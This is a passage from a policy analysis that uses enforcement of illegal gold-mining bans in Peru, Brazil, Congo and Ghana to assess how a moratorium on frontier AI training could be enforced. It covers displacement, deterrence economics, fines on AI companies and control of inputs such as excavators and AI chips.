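The three increases total 11.9 hectares a month, which lowers the net reduction from 148 to about 136, so displacement to these sites offset only 8% of the reduction. This figure assumes that the ban caused all of the increases. MAAP reads them as a sign that miners had moved from La Pampa, but some of the new mining might have happened anyway. Clearing also fell at the two remaining sites, Alto Malinowski and Camanti. The calculation omits them because the government extended the operation to surrounding areas in 2020, so raids might explain the decline there too.

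A bigger gap is the mining corridor across the highway, which MAAP left out because the legal status of mining there is complicated. Dethier and colleagues found that the legal areas lost 300 to 500 hectares of forest a year, or 25 to 42 a month. If the ban caused all of that loss, the net reduction in deforestation would be 94 to 111 hectares a month, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the reduction at La Pampa. The true net reduction is probably higher, since people were already mining in the corridor before 2019. But some miners may have moved beyond the areas either study covered. By 2025 miners were working in nine regions of the Peruvian Amazon, although MAAP's *Current situation of gold mining in the Peruvian Amazon* (2025) links the current increase to the gold price.

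Mongabay reports that clearing in the legal areas more than offset the progress in La Pampa, but it counts only regrowth as progress, at 100 to 300 hectares a year. The operation also prevented about 1,800 hectares of new clearing a year, if miners would otherwise have continued at their old pace. The comparison leaves this out, so it doesn't show that the net effect was negative.

In a study of La Pampa alone, a miner who crossed the highway would look the same as one who had stopped. Using the neighbouring area as a comparison group can make the error worse. If clearing falls by 148 hectares a month at the target and rises by 12 next door, the estimated reduction is 160 hectares, although the ban prevented only 136. Governments also tend to act where mining is worst, and in some of those places it would have declined without a raid. An AI regulator that counted only the training runs it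 had halted at home would miss any that moved abroad.

In Peru, the estimated reduction in forest clearing shrank as researchers mapped more places. By December 2021, clearing was down 96% in La Pampa, but only 62% across all the sites in MAAP's *Illegal Gold Mining in the Peruvian Amazon* (2022). In four Indigenous communities, clearing had more than doubled.

### Brazil's Yanomami territory

The Yanomami Indigenous Territory, on Brazil's border with Venezuela, is about the size of Portugal. An estimated 20,000 illegal miners were there when President Lula's government declared a public health emergency on 20 January 2023 and began to evict them. About 1,200 military personnel supported the federal police and environmental agents, according to Diálogo Américas' *Brazil expels illegal miners from indigenous lands*. The forces have mainly targeted the miners' transport. They have destroyed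 108 airstrips and 64 aircraft since 2024, according to *Yanomami denunciam invasões de garimpeiros perto do 2º turno* (Borges, 2026).

The Instituto Socioambiental (ISA), a Brazilian non-profit, examines satellite images of the Yanomami Indigenous Territory every month and outlines the land that miners have damaged. MAAP's *Illegal gold mining in Yanomami Indigenous Territory (northern Brazilian Amazon)* (2026) gives ISA's figures for newly mined land as nearly 1,800 hectares in 2022, 330 in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 45 in 2025. Amazon Mining Watch, a separate automated system, detected less mining but a similar decline, from 850 hectares in 2022 to none in 2025.

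Both series count only newly mined land, and official figures suggest that many miners kept working old pits at first. The Brazilian government (2025) put the active mining area at 4,570 hectares in March 2024, more than a year into the operation, and at 269 hectares in February 2025. ISA mapped a total of only about 5,500 hectares of mining in the territory, so if the official figure is right, miners were still using most of it in early 2024. In November 2023 the Ministry of Defence announced a cut of almost 80%, which fits the decline in new mining but not the figures for active area. The large fall in active mining therefore seems to have come during 2024, when security forces carried out 3,536 operations, according to the Brazilian government (2025).

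Hundreds of miners remained in Yanomami territory in early 2025, according to Mongabay's *Yanomami sees success two years into Amazon miner evictions but fears remain* (2025), and they have become harder to find. ISA mapped 121 patches of new mining that year, nine in ten smaller than a hectare. Residents sent in a video of miners working at night and reported a quad-bike trail that would bypass a new government checkpoint. Mining has also shifted towards the Venezuelan border, where pilots can use airstrips beyond the reach of Brazilian forces, and into the Ericó area, which previously had no clear signs of mining on land.

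There is less evidence that miners moved to other Indigenous lands. In the Kuruaya territory, in the Xingu basin, miners cleared about 3 hectares in 2023, 13.4 in 2024 and 17.8 in the first seven months of 2025, according to MAAP's *Expansion of illegal gold mining in the Xingu Basin*. The timing fits displacement, but PBS's *Brazil gold mining rush brings deforestation and mercury risks to the Amazon* (2026) attributes the wider mining rush to the gold price. Annual clearing in the Yanomami territory also fell by about 1,750 hectares, far more than miners cleared in Kuruaya.

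Operations in other territories had mixed results. Greenpeace's *Yanomami health crisis 3 years later* reports that new mining in the Munduruku territory was 42% lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. In the Kayapó territory it was 2% higher, but miners opened no new areas after evictions began in May. Seta (2026), in *Indígenas Kayapó se colocam em risco para bloquear garimpo ilegal*, reports that in part of the Kayapó lands the number of invaders later quadrupled within two months of a police operation. In the Sararé territory, near Bolivia, Abbud (2026), in *Ouro, escavadeiras e fuzis*, reports that the criminal organisation Comando Vermelho directs the machines that clear the forest. A federal task force has worked there since late March 2026 and estimates that it has cost the miners 93.3 million reais, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo amplia operações contra garimpo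 na Terra Sararé* (2026).

The largest unknown is how much mining moved from Brazil to Venezuela, which nobody seems to have worked out. Amazon Mining Watch detected 1,533 hectares of new mining in Venezuela's Indigenous territories between July and September 2026, almost twice what it found in the Yanomami territory in all of 2022. The net effect of the Brazilian operation could be close to 1,750 hectares a year, or much less if a lot of this mining moved from Brazil.

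Inside the territory, mining was still falling three years after the operation began, but the state has had to keep enforcing the ban. Brasil de Fato's *Ações federais retiram 10 aeronaves e 15 pistas do garimpo* (2026) counts 1,391 enforcement actions from July to October 2026. That is about 11 a day, slightly more than the daily average for 2024 if the government counted both in the same way. After the first round of the presidential election on 4 October, Yanomami associations reported that miners were phoning communities to announce their return. Borges reports that, according to one association, miners were dividing up land because they expected Flávio Bolsonaro to win. If so, they expected a change of government to end the ban.

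### Congo's ban and the boycott that followed

On 9 September 2010 President Joseph Kabila suspended all small-scale mining in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema, three eastern provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The suspension lasted until 10 March 2011. According to *Le pari qui paralysait* (Geenen, Kamundala and Iragi), the motives were to cut off money to criminal groups that had taken over the mines and to bring small-scale miners into a formal system. Formalisation would have been a huge task, because up to 90% of the region's mineral production and export was informal, according to an estimate cited in *A dangerous bet* (Geenen, 2012).

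Kabila had no neutral force to enforce the order. Armed groups or soldiers were regularly present at roughly half of eastern Congo's small-scale mines, where they mostly made money by taxing the miners illegally. Geenen argues that the ban merely transferred control of the mines from rebels and disloyal army units to officers and politicians closer to Kabila.

A boycott then replaced the ban. In July 2010 the US Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 1502 requires companies listed on the US stock market to trace their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold and declare whether it is free of links to conflict in Congo. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) explains that the law set no penalty for ignoring it, but companies feared bad publicity and many found it simpler to stop buying from the region. Two coalitions of electronics companies, whose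 members included Apple and Microsoft, refused minerals from smelters that could not show they were conflict-free. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, pulled out.

Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten dropped sharply between 2010 and 2012, and satellite images show that forest clearing slowed around the mines for these minerals but not around gold mines. Tin ore is bulky and has to go through a smelter, while gold is easy to hide. Smugglers kept carrying gold over the eastern borders, and some Chinese buyers kept buying the other minerals at a large discount.

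Armed groups also adapted. Parker and Vadheim studied 659 mining sites with data up to 2012 and found that the law raised the probability of looting by at least 143% and shifted battles towards gold-mining areas. They suggest that armed groups had little need to rob local people while they earned money from tin mines, but once that income stopped, they looted civilians or fought rivals for the gold mines.

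Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 sites and data up to 2015. They compared 27 affected territories with 43 others, before and after July 2010, and controlled for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier conflict. For every ten gold mines in an affected territory, the monthly probability of a battle rose by 1.2 percentage points. The average affected territory had 46.8 gold mines, so its probability rose by 5.6 points, an increase of about 44% from 12.7% before the law. The same calculation gives increases of 51% for looting and 28% for violence against civilians. Looting fell slightly in places with more tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but this result is statistically weak.

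These estimates cannot separate the effect of Kabila's ban from that of the American law, because the two began within months of each other and covered nearly the same territories. The method also assumes that, without these policies, conflict would have followed parallel trends in both groups of territories. That assumption may not hold, because the M23 rebellion of 2012 and 2013 took place in North Kivu and had causes well beyond mining law. But the increase in violence is large enough that a net effect measured in hectares or tonnes would leave out the most serious harm.

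### Conditions behind the more successful bans

In La Pampa the Peruvian state concentrated its forces on one known area, while Ghana's ban covered a whole country. The Yanomami territory is far larger than La Pampa, but mining there used to cluster around airstrips, so the authorities had fewer places to watch. For frontier AI, the places to watch would be large data centres. However, a small enforcement area is also easier to leave. Miners in La Pampa only had to cross a road, and an AI developer would only need one suitable country outside the ban.

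The evidence most strongly supports a continuous enforcement presence. The gains in La Pampa began to reverse when the police left, and short raids elsewhere achieved even less. MAAP's *Transboundary illegal gold mining* reports that operations in May and November 2025 on the Puré River, which runs from Colombia into Brazil, each reduced clearing on the Colombian side for about two months before it rose again. Keeping inspectors at data centres permanently would be fairly easy, but no government could guarantee that the next one would leave them there. AI companies could keep their chips and staff in the hope that an election would end the moratorium, much as miners in Brazil reportedly did, and could probably resume training faster than a miner can rebuild a camp.

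Brazil enforced its ban in large part by controlling access routes. Planes are the only way into parts of the Yanomami territory, so destroying airstrips and aircraft cuts off fuel and supplies. Smelters were a similar bottleneck in Congo's tin trade. AI chips resemble tin because few factories make them, but model weights and research ideas are at least as easy to smuggle as gold.

It is less clear how much other sources of income contributed. Jobs are scarce in Madre de Dios, as SciTechDaily notes, and the main alternative for La Pampa's miners was to mine legally on the other side of the highway. A ban can do a lot of harm when miners have no alternative, as it did in Congo. GoodElectronics' *Impact of the presidential ban on mining and trading of minerals* reports that the price of a 100-kilogram bag of beans fell from $48 to $42 within weeks, as food traders lost their customers in the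 mining camps. Geenen also links a rise in thefts and armed attacks during the ban to unemployment. AI developers would be much better placed under a moratorium, because they could keep selling access to existing models and their engineers could find other well-paid work. But a company that had built data centres expecting stronger models could still lose a lot of money.

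## Profit, risk of detection and size of penalty

In 2019 Ghana raised the minimum prison term for illegal mining to 15 years, but it has convicted so few miners that the average miner has little reason to fear the penalty. AI companies should be easier to deter, because they are few and have large assets that a state can seize. But the fines in current AI laws are small compared with what a company might gain by breaking a moratorium.

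### The break-even probability

Economists usually start from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats an offender as someone who weighs gains against costs, as in any other economic choice. Let G be the gain from breaking a ban, compared with the best lawful alternative. Let F be the penalty, and p the probability that the state punishes the violator. Suppose also that a violator who is punished loses the gain, for example because police seize the gold. The violator then keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p, so the expected profit is:

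(1 − p)G − pF = G − p(G + F)

Breaking the ban pays when this is greater than zero, which means when:

p < G/(G + F)

The break-even probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the penalty equals the gain, the state has to punish at least half of all violators. A penalty of nine times the gain lowers that minimum to one in ten, and a penalty of 99 times the gain lowers it to one in a hundred.

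Becker's p is the combined probability of discovery, arrest and conviction, so a weakness at any stage reduces it. A state that discovers half of all violators, arrests half of those it discovers and convicts half of those it arrests will punish only one in eight.

In Becker's own model, an offender who is caught is punished but keeps the proceeds. Breaking the ban is then profitable whenever p is below G/F, and a penalty smaller than the gain never deters anyone, even if punishment is certain. This version may suit AI better, because police can confiscate gold, but a company that has trained a forbidden model may keep a copy, and its engineers will remember how they trained it.

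Both formulas assume that violators care only about the average outcome. Someone who dreads prison will stop at a lower probability of punishment than the formulas predict, while someone who is desperate, or sure of not getting caught, may continue at a higher one.

### How violators and prices respond

*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) shows that the highest possible fine is not always the best one, because violators spend money on not getting caught. This is one problem with catching very few people and punishing them very harshly, which seems a bargain under the formula because police and inspectors are expensive, while a longer sentence costs nothing to write into law.

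The formula above shows why. Expected profit is G − p(G + F), so lowering p by ten percentage points gains a violator a tenth of G + F. If G is $1 billion and F is $1 million, that reduction is worth about $100 million. If F is $2 billion, it is worth $300 million, which justifies spending much more on concealment. A bribe can likewise lower an arrested miner's chance of punishment, and a 15-year sentence makes a larger bribe worth paying.

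Some of this spending might help a moratorium on AI. A developer who scatters chips across many small sites to hide them will probably train more slowly, and delay is one purpose of a moratorium. Malik's result is still a reason not to rely on heavy penalties alone, since they could make the remaining violators harder to find.

Enforcement can also raise the reward for those who keep breaking the law. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) study this effect in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, mainly using the example of illegal drugs. When the state punishes producers, supply falls and the price rises. If demand is inelastic, meaning that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, total spending on the drug increases. Suppose enforcement cuts sales by 10% and raises the price by 30%. Sellers' revenue then grows by 17%, since 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. According to a summary from Chicago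 Booth, a business school, the resources that go into trafficking increase too. The state can still reduce consumption, but each further reduction costs society more.

A ban raises the price of gold less than the price of drugs, because gold is priced on a world market and Ghana's miners supply too little to move that price much. However, the 2017 ban also stopped licensed miners, which may have left illegal miners with less competition for land, workers and excavators. Their costs could therefore have fallen, even though the price of gold did not rise.

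A moratorium on AI could have a stronger effect on price, because it would cover most or all of the companies that make the product. Competition is currently pushing prices down. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 through discounts and price cuts on new models. If the law kept every rival's models at today's level, a company with a better model could charge a lot more for it. The company would struggle to sell the model openly without being detected, but it could use it privately for research or financial trading, or sell it to a government that wanted an advantage.

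Fines also have a practical limit, because nobody can pay more than they have. A fine of $1 million has no more effect than a fine of $1,000 on someone whose only assets are tools worth $1,000. Governments use prison partly for this reason, but prison deters people only if courts convict offenders.

### What a Ghanaian miner stands to gain

Gold cost roughly $1,250 an ounce in 2017, when the ban began. On 4 December 2026 it traded at $3,720, nearly three times as much before adjusting for inflation (Hoffman, 2026, *Gold price trades near $3,720/oz after preliminary Consumer Sentiment rises to 55.7*). That is below the $4,700 average the World Bank forecast for the year in April (Databoks, *The World Bank's gold price projection for 2027*), and the price may fall further behind earlier expectations.

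Profits can rise faster than the price of gold. A miner who spends $1,000 to dig up an ounce would have made $250 in 2017 and would make $2,720 now, about 11 times as much. In practice, some of this would go on more expensive fuel, land and labour. But even if the gain only tripled, the state would have to punish a much larger share of miners to deter mining with the same penalty. If the penalty was worth nine times the old gain, it would be worth only three times the new one, and the probability of punishment at which miners break even would rise from 10% to 25%.

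A hired labourer receives only part of the gain. A gram of gold was worth about $40 at world prices in 2017 and is worth about $120 today. A labourer whose share was a tenth of a gram a day would have earned $4 then and would earn $12 now, before the gold buyer took a cut. Whether that is attractive depends on what the same person could earn from farming or casual work, and there is no reason for those earnings to follow the gold price. Mining can even make these alternatives worse. *Senior Ghana politician jailed for 20 yrs over illegal mining* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision, mentions threats to cocoa production among the effects of galamsey.

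The financier who pays for the excavator has more to gain than the labourers and is less likely to be at the pit when soldiers arrive. A raid that arrests only labourers therefore leaves the most profitable part of the business with a low risk of detection.

### Longer sentences, few convictions

In August 2019 Ghana's Parliament increased the penalties for illegal mining and gold trading through the *Minerals and Mining (Amendment) Act, 2019*. *Overview of Offences & Penalties under the Minerals & Mining (Amendment) Act* (2021), a presentation for judges by Ghana's Minerals Commission, describes the changes. A penalty unit is worth 12 cedis.

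| Offence | Before 2019 | Since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale mining without a licence | Up to 5 years in prison, a fine of up to 36,000 cedis, or both | 15 to 25 years and a fine of 120,000 to 180,000 cedis |
| Small-scale mining by a foreigner | Up to 20 years, a fine, or both | 20 to 25 years, then deportation; the fine is 1.2 to 4.2 million cedis |
| Helping a foreigner to mine | 5 to 10 years | 15 to 25 years |
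| Supplying an excavator illegally | No specific offence | 15 to 25 years, a fine of 600,000 to 1.2 million cedis, or both |

President Akufo-Addo explained the minimum terms by saying that judges had granted bail to accused miners, who then disappeared. In GhanaWeb's *Galamseyers to get 15-25 years in jail*, he says the government thought it important "to take away the discretion from the judges". But minimum terms apply only after conviction, so they don't stop defendants from disappearing before trial, and longer sentences give them more reason to do so.

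Courts have imposed the new terms. MyJoyOnline's *21 illegal miners jailed* reports that one group of four miners received 15 years each and another group of five received 20, all with fines of 120,000 cedis. But such cases are rare. In September 2024 the attorney-general, Godfred Dame, said courts had convicted 76 people since August 2021, most of them under the 2019 law, according to Ghanaian Times' *Galamsey menace govts secures conviction of 76 galamseyers including 18 foreigners*. More than 850 others were on trial.

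That is about 25 convictions a year. By the figures given earlier, about 730,000 people in Ghana work in small-scale gold mining and perhaps three quarters of them work outside licensed mines, which makes about 550,000 illegal miners. Their average chance of conviction was therefore about one in 22,000 a year. At that rate, when Ghana tripled the sentence from five years to 15, the average illegal miner's expected time in prison rose only from about two hours to six for each year of mining.

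This estimate is rough and may undercount convictions. Graphic Online's *Illegal mining prosecution 187 jailed in Eastern Region 250 people on trial* reports 187 convictions in 48 cases in the Eastern Region alone since 2017, although Newscenta notes that most of those defendants were tried under an older law with lighter penalties. If the true national conviction rate were ten times higher, the expected sentence would still be only two and a half days. The risk also varies widely between miners. A foreigner operating heavy machinery beside a patrolled river runs a much greater risk than a villager with a shovel, and 18 of the 76 people convicted were foreigners.

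Officials disagree about the stage at which cases fail. Emmanuel Armah-Kofi Buah, lands minister in the government that took over in 2025, told reporters that only 35 of 845 people arrested from 2022 to 2024, or 4%, were prosecuted, according to the news site MyJoyOnline. This is hard to reconcile with Dame's figure of 850 defendants, unless Buah counted only some agencies' arrests or Dame included many older cases. Dame was defending his own record and Buah was criticising his predecessors'. By either account, few arrests had led to a conviction.

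Enforcement has increased since then. MyJoyOnline reports 1,345 arrests in the first months of 2025, about one for every 400 illegal miners by the estimate above. It also reports that more than 600 suspects were on trial by October. Some of them may have been arrested in earlier years, but the share of suspects who reach court has probably risen well above 4%.

The courts have also convicted someone powerful. In July 2026 the High Court in Accra sentenced Bernard Antwi-Boasiako, the Ashanti regional chairman of the New Patriotic Party, to 20 years with hard labour after finding that he had unlawfully assigned mineral rights and facilitated unlicensed mining. New Vision calls this the most high-profile conviction so far. His party rejects the verdict and is appealing, according to allAfrica's *Fight Against Illegal Mining* (2026).

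One such case could deter financiers more than the convictions of dozens of labourers, because it changes what people with connections expect. But police carried out the raid that led to the case in April 2025, after his party had lost power. Financiers might conclude that nobody is safe, or only that they should stay close to whichever party is in office.

The longer sentences have not visibly reduced the supply of gold. Miningmx's *Ghana jails opposition figure over illegal mining* reports that the state buying agency, GoldBod, bought up to 54 tons from small-scale miners in the first half of 2026, which put Ghana on track to match or beat the previous year's record output. Some of that gold came from licensed miners or would previously have gone to smugglers, and the high price would have encouraged mining under any law. The sentences may still have deterred some mining, but not enough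 to outweigh other factors.

### Fines on AI companies

Current AI laws punish companies for breaching duties such as reporting safety incidents, not for breaking a moratorium, but their fines suggest what amounts legislators consider normal. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps fines for a first violation at $1 million. The European Union's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

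Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan. Four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, 3% of which is just over $2 billion.

The table is an illustration based on assumed values for the chips, the company and the gain from secretly training a forbidden model. The assumed gain is $1 billion after costs, slightly more than the $974 million operating profit that Anthropic reported for the second quarter.

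| Penalty | Cost to the company | Break-even probability if it loses the gain | Break-even probability if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's maximum for a first violation | $1 million | 99.9% | None; breaking the ban always pays |
| 3% of a $68 billion turnover | $2.04 billion | 33% | 49% |
| Loss of its AI chips | $20 billion | 4.8% | 5% |
| Closure | $300 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% |

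A fine of $1 million would deter this company only if punishment were practically certain. The European maximum fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were about 33%, which may be achievable. If inspectors had a 3% chance each week of discovering a secret training run, they would have about a 33% chance of finding it within 13 weeks. But they would also have to prove the violation and impose the full fine, and if they succeeded only after training had ended, the company might keep the model. Deterrence would then require the higher probability of 49%.

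The results depend heavily on the assumed gain. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in one quarter, so a model clearly better than anything on the market could be worth far more than $1 billion. With a gain of $20 billion that the company would lose if punished, the break-even probability is 91% for the European fine, 50% for the loss of the chips and 6% for closure. A company that expected its model to bring lasting dominance might ignore any fine it could afford.

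### Chips, closure and prison

Taking a company's chips delays its next training run, an advantage that the table leaves out. The company must first find new chips, whereas after paying a fine it can start another run the next day. Burning a miner's excavator also causes a delay, though the miner may be able to hire another within days.

The threat of closure is a strong deterrent only if the company believes that the government would carry it out. The company's investors and the customers who rely on its models would object, and the government might worry about handing the market to foreign rivals. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance of discovery but only a 1% chance that the government would then close it, p is 0.5%, barely above the break-even level in the table. A smaller penalty that officials are willing to impose could deter more. If every violation led to closure, a company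 that exceeded a compute threshold by accident would also have a strong reason to hide the mistake.

Fines on a company may not deter the people who make its decisions. An executive can receive a bonus for a successful model, while shareholders bear most of the fine. A prison sentence falls on the executive personally. Suppose that an executive would gain $50 million from a violation and would give up $500 million to avoid the likely sentence. The violation would be worth the risk only if the chance of prison were below 50/550, or about 9%. A much lower chance would probably deter many executives, since someone who is already rich has little need for another $50 million and a lot to lose by going to prison. The bill by Sanders and Casar includes terms of up to 20 years, within the range that Ghana now imposes on miners. Ghana's experience suggests that the length of the term would matter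 less than whether prosecutors could identify who ordered a training run and convict them.

Prosecutors enforcing a moratorium on frontier AI would have a better chance of penalising violators than prosecutors in Ghana. A large AI company has registered offices, known data centres, bank accounts and publicly named senior staff. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan, so it could easily pay a $2 billion fine. The state could also threaten the company's lawful business, which an illegal miner often does not have. No government could imprison half a million miners, but a state could investigate every one of a few AI companies.

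This advantage could shrink during a long moratorium. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. The company presumably expects growth to cover these bills, and some of that growth depends on better models. If a moratorium left a developer close to bankruptcy, a fine or even closure would do little to deter its owners from building a forbidden model that might save the business. A government could reduce that danger by letting companies renegotiate their contracts or use the new data centres to run existing models.

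Small developers are harder to deter. An anonymous group that rents chips through a shell company has no turnover to fine and nothing to close. The penalty would have to be prison, as it would for a miner, and the state would first have to identify the group's members.

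## Controlling the supply of excavators, mercury and AI chips

A government can enforce a ban by controlling the supplies that the banned activity needs, so that it polices a few suppliers instead of many users. Ghana has held thousands of excavators at its ports since 2025, but illegal miners also use dredging machines that local workshops can build. AI chips should be much easier to control, because only a few companies can make them. Some chips have still got past US export controls, and a moratorium on frontier AI could tolerate far less leakage than controls meant to slow China down.

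### What makes an input controllable

An input's supply is easiest to control when few companies make it, it has no substitute, officials can trace each unit, and it has few lawful uses. If builders and farmers buy the input as well as offenders, officials cannot refuse every sale and have to judge each buyer's intentions.

| Input | Makers | Substitutes | Traceability | Lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
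| Excavators | Many, in several countries | Hand tools, which are far slower | Good, since each machine is large and can carry a tracker | Construction, roads, licensed mines |
| Chanfangs (river dredging machines) | Many small workshops | Excavators on the riverbank | Poor | Few, but the engine has others |
| Mercury | Many traders | Cyanide, or equipment that separates gold by weight | Poor, since a small bottle goes a long way | Few |
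| Fuel | Many sellers | None for a motorised mine | Poor after sale | Transport, farming, power |
| AI chips | One company fabricates almost all the advanced ones | Older or consumer chips, which are less efficient | Good for new chips | Most current uses of AI |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes a similar case for controlling computing power. Frontier AI requires it, large clusters are easy to detect, and inspectors can measure a cluster's capacity. A government can also withhold chips, which it can hardly do with data or algorithms. The board's list omits whether a resource has lawful uses, the criterion on which chips do worst. A moratorium that let people keep using existing models would have to let companies keep buying chips, or at least replacing them, while ensuring that nobody used them for a forbidden training run.

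### Excavators at the port

Ghana spent $205 million on imported excavators in 2023, more than twice as much as Nigeria, according to trade data analysed by MyJoyOnline. Almost half the spending went to China and a third to India. The total from 2013 to 2023 was $967 million, enough for about 19,000 machines at an assumed average price of $50,000. Most of these would have entered the country before anyone tracked them.

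In June 2025 Ghana's transport ministry announced a policy, "No Permit, No Excavator", that requires importers to get its approval before they ship a machine (Graphic Online, *Ghana bans importation of excavators in bid to curb illegal mining*). In September the transport minister, Joseph Bukari Nikpe, told shipping lines to stop bringing in excavators altogether. He argued that those already in Ghana "can take care of any genuine work for years" (Graphic Online, *No more excavators*, 2025). He may well be right, but illegal miners could also use those machines for years.

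Before an excavator can leave the port, the importer has to declare who will use it and where, MyJoyOnline reports. The Minerals Commission, which regulates mining, then fits a tracking device and sets a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that lets officials see when the machine leaves its declared area. The legal basis is a 2020 regulation, but the government only began the programme in July 2025. The first three rows below come from Graphic Online's *Lands Minister*, and the last from *Mahama reveals 6,060 excavators held at ports, 2,059 fitted with trackers* (2026).

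| Date | Machines registered | Tracking devices fitted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,015 | 647 |
| January 2026 | 1,800 | 1,033 |
| July 2026 | 4,300 | 1,864 |
| October 2026 | 6,060 | 2,059 |

The rows may not be fully comparable, since the first is a national total and the later ones seem to cover machines at the ports. Still, registrations rose by 1,760 between July and October, while officials fitted only 195 more trackers. In July, more than 3,000 excavators sat unclaimed at Tema, the main port, and the lands minister did not explain why. Some importers probably could not name a lawful user, in which case the rule has kept their machines away from illegal mines. Others may be delayed by paperwork or waiting for the government to relax the rule.

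The figures also suggest that ships kept bringing excavators after the government told them to stop, though perhaps at a slower rate. In June 2025 Nikpe said that more than 200 arrived every day, but also that about 1,200 had accumulated in the three weeks since he halted clearance, which is about 57 a day. Registrations between January and October 2026 averaged about 15 a day. If registrations kept pace with arrivals, imports had fallen by almost three quarters from 57 a day.

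An effect on mining is harder to find. Trackers show where cooperative owners' machines are, and an illegal miner with an older, unregistered excavator has no reason to register it. Ocquaye (2025), in *Ghana and China Have a Shared Responsibility*, also describes construction companies that import excavators for lawful work and hire them out to illegal miners. Ocquaye, a former translator for Chinese construction firms in Ghana, relies partly on what he saw in that job. A geofence could expose such hiring if the machine has a tracker and somebody acts on the alert.

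In a September editorial, *Galamsey* (2026), The Ghanaian Chronicle complained that illegal mining "continues unabated" despite the import ban and the trackers. This is an impression, not a measurement, but the state's gold purchases from small-scale miners were also near record levels in the first half of 2026. The share of excavators at raided sites that carry a tracker would be a better test, but the government has not published it.

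### Machines that a workshop can build

Chinese miners brought excavators and bulldozers to Ghana, along with the design for the chanfang, a floating dredge that sucks up gravel from a riverbed and washes out the gold. The number of Chinese miners peaked at about 50,000 in 2013, according to CDD-Ghana (2026), a Ghanaian research organisation that interviewed miners, financiers and academics. Crackdowns have made them less visible, but CDD-Ghana finds that many still provide money and equipment while a Ghanaian partner holds the licence. One Chinese businesswoman said she started a mine with about a tenth of the necessary money, a Ghanaian who had a licence and a Chinese partner who had equipment.

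The technology also remained in Ghana after the government deported its owners. Ocquaye found workshops making and selling chanfang parts at a market in Kumasi, Ghana's second city. A chanfang is little more than an engine and washing equipment on a wooden platform that floats on empty barrels. MyJoyOnline reports that miners assemble it in the bush from local materials and an imported engine. Colonel William Nortey, a commander of Operation Vanguard, said his force had destroyed more than 10,800 of these machines and that "more and more are coming in".

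Licensed small-scale miners want the government to restrict imports of the engine, according to MyJoyOnline. The restriction is sensible because the engine is the one part that a village workshop cannot easily make. But the engine has other uses, so a ban would also hurt people outside mining.

The Environmental Protection Authority restricted the finished machine instead. On 29 October 2025 it banned anyone from making, importing, selling or using a chanfang without a permit, as GhanaWeb's *Galamsey* (2025) reports. GhanaWeb also reported that a week later the authority closed a Chinese-owned warehouse in the Ashanti region, alleging that the machines were stored and made there.

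A year after the ban, new machines were still easy to get. In October 2026 a team from NAIMOS, the secretariat that leads raids on illegal mines, destroyed 28 chanfangs at Eshaem, near the Ankobra River. On the way back it found a truck delivering 22 new ones to a store, enough to replace most of those it had destroyed. NAIMOS then said it would pursue the people who make, sell, store and transport mining equipment, and those who knowingly rent it out, according to Adom Online's *Galamsey* (2026).

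This policy has not produced results yet. There are surely fewer workshops than miners, and workshops, unlike dredges, cannot be moved away, so raiding them should be a better use of soldiers' time. However, a welder who loses a workshop can set up another cheaply, and prosecutors will have to prove that people who rent out pumps and excavators knew what their customers planned.

### Mercury and fuel

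In 2012, Peru used Legislative Decree 1103 to put mercury, cyanide and fuel under special controls, and it later set quotas for fuel sales in Madre de Dios. These controls did not stop mining from spreading, and La Pampa was still filling with mining ponds when police and soldiers arrived in 2019. Mining might have grown faster without the controls, but nobody seems to have measured their effect separately.

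Fuel is hard to restrict because everybody needs it. A quota small enough to stop dredges would also stop buses and fishing boats, and a larger one would let people resell fuel to miners. Brazil had more success in Yanomami territory, where it could attack the airstrips instead of the fuel trade.

Mercury has fewer lawful uses, but miners need so little of it that smuggling is easy. A litre weighs 13.5 kilograms, so a miner who uses one gram of mercury for each gram of gold can extract about $1.6 million of gold with it at today's price. After Peru tightened its rules, legal imports there stopped, while Bolivia became one of the world's largest importers and a source of smuggled mercury for its neighbours.

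Even a perfectly enforced mercury ban would not necessarily reduce mining. *Mercury and artisanal and small-scale gold mining*, a review of the alternatives, cites a study of Colombian ore in which cyanide recovered about 84% of the gold and mercury only about 19%. Mercury-free equipment costs from $40 for a simple sluice to $45,000 or more for a full plant, and the poorest miners can afford few of the options. A ban could therefore push them out while better-funded miners switched to a method that yields more gold. It would still be worth having to protect people's health and the rivers, but it might even increase gold output.

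### From lithography machine to data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the few companies that the advanced AI chip industry depends on. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, at a scale no other company can match.

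These companies give governments control over different things. Withholding lithography machines would prevent new factories from opening years later, but would not affect existing ones. Withholding memory would limit the number of finished chips within months. Packaging is a good place to count chips, because nearly every advanced AI chip passes through it nearly finished.

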